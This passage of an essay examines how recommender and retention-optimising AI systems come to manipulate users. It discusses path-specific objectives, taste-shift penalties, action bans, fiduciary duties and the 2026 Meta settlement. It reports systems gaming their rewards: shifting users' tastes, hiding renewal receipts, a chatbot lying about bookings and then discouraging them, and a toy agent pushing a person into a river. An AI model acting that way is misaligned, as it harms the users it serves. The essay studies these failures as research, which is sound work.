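One protection is to ask a random sample of users a question whose answers no system trains on. But a company that tests 20 versions of a product and releases the one that scores best on this question is still optimising that score. If all 20 are equally good, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of one point, the winner will look about 1.9 points better than average. The company should test the winner again on new users before believing the result.

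Broader questions about satisfaction or well-being come closer to measuring customer welfare, but they rarely detect the effect of a ranking change, which usually moves well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. As in the studies of people who quit social media, a small average effect can hide a serious effect on a few people.

### Reminders and payments

A subscription service can learn more from whether people stay when it makes leaving easy. Suppose the film service has 10,000 subscribers, and each month it emails a random 500 of them a summary of what they pay and what they have watched, with a button that cancels immediately. Ordinarily 95% of subscribers stay each month, but only 83% of those who get the email do. So about 12% of subscribers are paying for a service they would cancel if they were reminded of it and could leave easily.

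This measure can distinguish a better catalogue from extra cancellation screens. The screens might raise ordinary retention from 95% to 97%, but retention among people with a cancel button in their email would stay at 83%. A better catalogue would raise both numbers. If the service trained its system on retention among people who got the email, adding the screens would not increase the system's reward.

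The replacement payment cards that Einav and colleagues studied work like an accidental version of this test. But a firm that runs it deliberately loses money. The email would lead about 60 extra people to cancel each month, which would cost the film service about $10,000, or $168 per person. An uplift model would class these customers as "sleeping dogs" and exclude them from the mailing. Firms with more of them would learn more from the test but also lose more money, so they have a stronger reason not to run it.

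People can also pass the test when the service is bad for them. RTM, the gambler who craved the marketing he received, would probably have ignored a polite reminder that he could stop. Someone whose tastes the system has changed would also stay, and their staying wouldn't show whether they are glad of the change.

Economists often measure how much a product benefits someone by asking how much money they would accept to give it up. To get an honest answer, they can ask the person to name a price, then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the person gets the money and has to give up the product. The best strategy is to name the true amount, because someone who needs $50 but says $30 might have to accept $40, and if they say $70 they might miss an offer of $60.

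The weekly viewer would need to be paid $5 to give up the film service for a month, since they get $20 worth of enjoyment and pay $15. The lapsed subscriber would need nothing. A firm could run this test on a few hundred customers a year, but it would be too slow and expensive for training a system.

A customer who demands a high price to give up a product doesn't always benefit much from it. A compulsive gambler might demand more to stop than someone who bets for fun. On social media, part of the price is compensation for being off the platform while friends are still on it, as it was for the students on TikTok. No single measure works for all these customers, so a firm would do better to use several and investigate when their results differ.

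### Removing the reward for influence

A firm could also leave the objective alone and reduce what its system gains by changing people. In the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a penalty kept a recommender from shifting users' tastes as much. The penalty depends on how much better the chosen items suit the user's present tastes than a set of "safe" ones:

penalty = value by present tastes − value by safe tastes

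Someone still has to specify which tastes are safe. Carroll and colleagues suggest including the tastes people would develop if recommendations were random, as a stand-in for having no recommender. They acknowledge that any such list will be incomplete, so the penalty will also discourage harmless changes, such as a user coming to love opera.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method that doesn't require judging which changes are good. The designer first picks out the part of the world that the system shouldn't use as a means to an end, such as a person's preferences. The system then scores each action by the reward it would bring if that part developed as it would have under some default action, so the system gets no credit for reward gained by changing that part.

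In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the push as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short path, because it can respond to the fall even though it has no reason to cause one.

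In the two-month example with the video app, a month of card videos followed by the new taste was worth $4.75, compared with $3.90 for two months of cookery. If the app scores the second month as though the user still liked cookery, starting with card videos is worth at most 0 + 0.95 × 2, or $1.90, so the app keeps showing cookery. If the user picks up a taste for card videos from a friend, the app will still show them.

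The same method could deal with the shop that made cancelling difficult. Obstruction was worth $20.51 per customer, and a better product was worth $15.38. If the shop calculates retention as though cancelling were as easy as before, obstruction is worth only $13.79, less than the better product.

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in the simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues. Users' interests changed more slowly than under ordinary training, the recommenders were nearly as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues had tried to reduce the change in users' interests by moving each recommender to a different group of users at every step. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, this reduced the change at first but eventually increased it, because the recommenders became more accurate and showed people more of the same topics.

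Users' interests still drifted under the path-specific objective, because even random recommendations change them in this simulation. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its ordinary behaviour is harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability. If the articles that most interest someone today also happen to radicalise them, a recommender will radicalise that person even if its objective doesn't reward doing so.

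The method also needs a good model of how customers would have behaved under the default action. Experiments alone can't provide this, except for effects one step ahead, because no customer can experience both actions. The designer also has to choose carefully which part to protect. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but let the recommender increase loyalty, reasoning that it is fine to earn loyalty through good service. A subscription firm that made the same choice would leave its system free to gain from obstructing customers.

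### Shorter horizons and forbidden actions

Shortening the horizon is much simpler, but it brings back heavy promotion and clickbait. Even the short-horizon recommender in the simulations shifted users' tastes. A shorter horizon makes most sense where the firm worries about slow manipulation and has another way to protect quality.

A firm can also forbid particular actions. It could prevent any system from editing the cancellation page, or let a marketing agent use only approved messages, as the agents at the delivery app did. Such rules are easy to explain and check, and they work even if nobody can measure customer welfare.

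Their weakness is that the system will move on to the next most profitable action. Suppose the shop bans obstruction, but its system can also stop sending the monthly receipts that remind people they are paying. If that raises retention from 90% to 93%, each customer is worth 2 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.93), or about $17.17, still more than the $15.38 from improving the product. The shop would have to ban that too, and then whatever the system found next. Similarly, once the chatbot could no longer lie about bookings, it learned to discourage them.

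Bans work best when the system chooses from a short list of options, such as prices or email templates. They are much weaker for a chatbot, because nobody can list every sentence that might make a user feel guilty about leaving.

### A duty of loyalty

All these methods depend on a company wanting to use them. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that companies offering AI assistants already owe their regular users a stronger duty than the terms of service impose. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, controls something important to another person and has to act in that person's interest. Lange thinks the same relationship arises when an assistant presents itself as being on the user's side, the user comes to rely on it, and the company can change it at will.

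He derives four duties from this relationship:

| Duty | What the company owes its users |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not to put its interest in engagement ahead of theirs |
| Care | To look for harms that build up too slowly for them to notice |
| Candour | To tell them about important facts and changes |
| Good faith | Not to remake the assistant for reasons they didn't agree to |

Under the duty of loyalty, a conflict of interest is wrong even if it does no harm. A trustee who puts a client's money into her own business has broken the rules even if the investment does well. By this standard, a company that lets retention targets influence how it trains a chatbot is at fault, whether or not the chatbot has manipulated anyone.

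Lange says the company should eliminate the conflict if it can. Otherwise it should keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, and if that is impossible, it should stop the activity. He proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design training and evaluation, so that retention targets don't influence training. Independent reviewers would check whether the training serves users' interests, and the company would record its reasons for each decision.

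Nobody has tested whether this separation changes what a chatbot learns. It would address the problem Béjar described at Meta, where pay depended mostly on user numbers and time spent. But both teams would still answer to the same executives, who could pick the version with the best retention, so the separation would have to cover release decisions as well as training.

Gambling firms and social media companies could gain by not finding out which customers were in trouble. Lange's proposed duty of care would change that incentive, because a company that could detect a growing pattern of harm but chose not to look would already be in breach. But to find such patterns, the company would have to watch its users more closely, which Lange admits would give it more power over them.

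The duty of good faith also protects users from well-meaning changes. A company that makes its assistant argue with people more often because it thinks this is good for them breaches the duty, even if it announces the change and loses money as a result. Lange suggests giving users a choice of settings where possible. People who want flattery could then choose a flattering chatbot, although he also argues that flattery breaches the duty of candour.

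The main objection is vagueness, because the law usually requires only a "reasonable" effort to look for harm, and a company will tend to consider expensive monitoring unreasonable. To address this, Lange proposes that outside experts examine the company's costs and publish their findings. This would help, but it adds another expense, and people can still disagree about what users' interests are.

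Legal scholars Khan and Pozen raised other doubts in 2019 about treating online platforms as fiduciaries. They questioned whether such duties could work when a platform's business conflicts with its users' interests, and how anyone could enforce them for so many users. They also worried that the fiduciary label could replace stronger regulation. Lange limits his proposal to AI assistants that people use over a long period and presents it as a complement to regulation. He accepts that companies might adopt the procedures without resolving the conflict of interest. That seems a serious risk, because creating an ethics team is much easier for a company than giving up a retention target.

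### What the Meta judgment limits

Meta's settlement with the states in Oakland became a court order when Judge Gonzalez Rogers signed it on 26 August 2026, and it took effect the next day, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site about digital advertising. The main settlement is for $17 billion and a separate agreement with Texas is for more than $1 billion, for a total of roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

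Most of the changes to the apps aren't due yet. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day and to offer teenagers a feed in chronological order. Its general deadline for complying is late February 2027. By default, teenagers will then get:

- a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram
- no access between midnight and 6am
- no notifications between 10pm and 7am, or during school hours
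- no counts of likes on their own or other people's posts

Only a supervising parent can loosen these limits. Messaging doesn't count towards the two hours, nor do videos of at least 22 minutes. Meta says it exempted messaging so that teenagers could stay in touch with friends and family. As PPC Land points out, the video exemption gives Meta a reason to steer teenagers towards long videos, although it can't recommend them to someone who has just reached the limit.

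The order limits what Meta can do and how long teenagers can use its apps, but it doesn't change what the personalised feed maximises. A teenager who spends 40 minutes a day on the apps could triple that before reaching the two-hour limit, so Meta still gains by making the feed harder to stop using. The limit mostly affects the heaviest users, who probably need it most, but even at two hours a day they would see far more advertisements than a moderate user.

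The chronological feed would change the objective, since it just shows the latest posts from accounts a teenager follows. But it is optional, and Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use such controls. In one Meta test, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the setting on. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. Meta will have to offer teenagers the chronological feed every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off. More teenagers may choose it as a result, but probably still a minority.

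A chronological feed isn't automatically better for people either. When researchers switched some users to one in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% and 20% respectively. Meta's usual ranking had been filtering out some of those posts.

The limits will tighten if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept similar ones. Teenagers would then get an hour a day on each Meta app, and the overnight block would run from 10pm to 7am. About $5 billion of Meta's payment also depends on its competitors, some of which would have to pay the states comparable sums. These conditions reduce Meta's fear of losing teenagers to a rival with no limits and give the states a financial reason to pursue those rivals. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, reports that some critics call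 the deal "regulatory capture via litigation".

EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that Meta will have to estimate the age of every user in the participating states, including adults. If new users refuse, Meta will treat them as teenagers after 14 days. The agreement limits how often Meta may mistake a teenager for an adult (3% for ages 13 to 15 and 10% for ages 16 and 17, with commercial age checks) but not how often it may mistake an adult for a teenager. Parents who supervise an account will also see the usernames of everyone their child messages. EFF would rather Meta gave users of all ages tools to set their own limits.

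That would respect teenagers' choices more, but the test with like counts suggests that few would use the tools. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people did use the limits they were free to set, which is more encouraging, though they were adult volunteers. EPIC, a privacy group, takes a middle position and calls the new commitments an improvement.

### Other laws

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It could apply to a chatbot that talks a vulnerable person into taking drugs. It would be harder to use against a chatbot that keeps people talking for an extra 90 seconds, or a subscription that costs each customer $15 a month.

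The EU's Digital Services Act bans deceptive design on online platforms and requires the largest ones to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 10 July 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram had broken the act through addictive design. PPC Land reports that the Commission named endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. Of the European actions, this one comes closest to addressing the objective, because it covers the recommender as well as the interface. The finding isn't final, and Meta could still change the outcome. The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on deceptive and addictive design, which it planned to propose in the last quarter of 2026.

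Laws on cancelling subscriptions are narrower. In the United States, a 2010 law requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges, and the FTC used it against Amazon. The FTC also wrote a broader rule requiring cancelling to be as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required analysis. A 2024 UK law will require an easy way to cancel and regular reminders to subscribers, similar to the film service's email, but in 2025 the government postponed those rules until at least autumn 2026.

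California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users who might mistake the chatbot for a person that it is an AI, and to have a plan for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours.

| Measure | What it mainly limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Meta judgment | Actions, and time spent by teenagers | In effect; most changes due by February 2027 |
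| EU AI Act ban | Manipulative actions that cause significant harm | Applies since February 2025 |
| Digital Services Act | Deceptive design, and risks to users | In force; findings against Meta are preliminary |
| Digital Fairness Act | Not yet settled | Proposal planned for late 2026 |
| US cancellation law | Obstructing cancellation | In force; broader rule struck down in 2025 |
| UK subscription rules | Obstruction, and silence about renewals | Passed; postponed to autumn 2026 or later |
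| California chatbot law | What companion chatbots disclose and do | In force since January 2026 |

None of these laws directly prohibits a company from training a system to maximise retention or lifetime value. An early version of the California bill came close by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

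A regulator can check a cancellation page by trying to cancel, but to check an objective it would need to see the reward a company used in training and how the company chose which version to release. The auditor in the Meta case will have access to internal documents and raw data, so this kind of inspection is possible. But the auditor's job is to check whether Meta keeps to the agreement, which leaves Meta to decide what its personalised feed should maximise.
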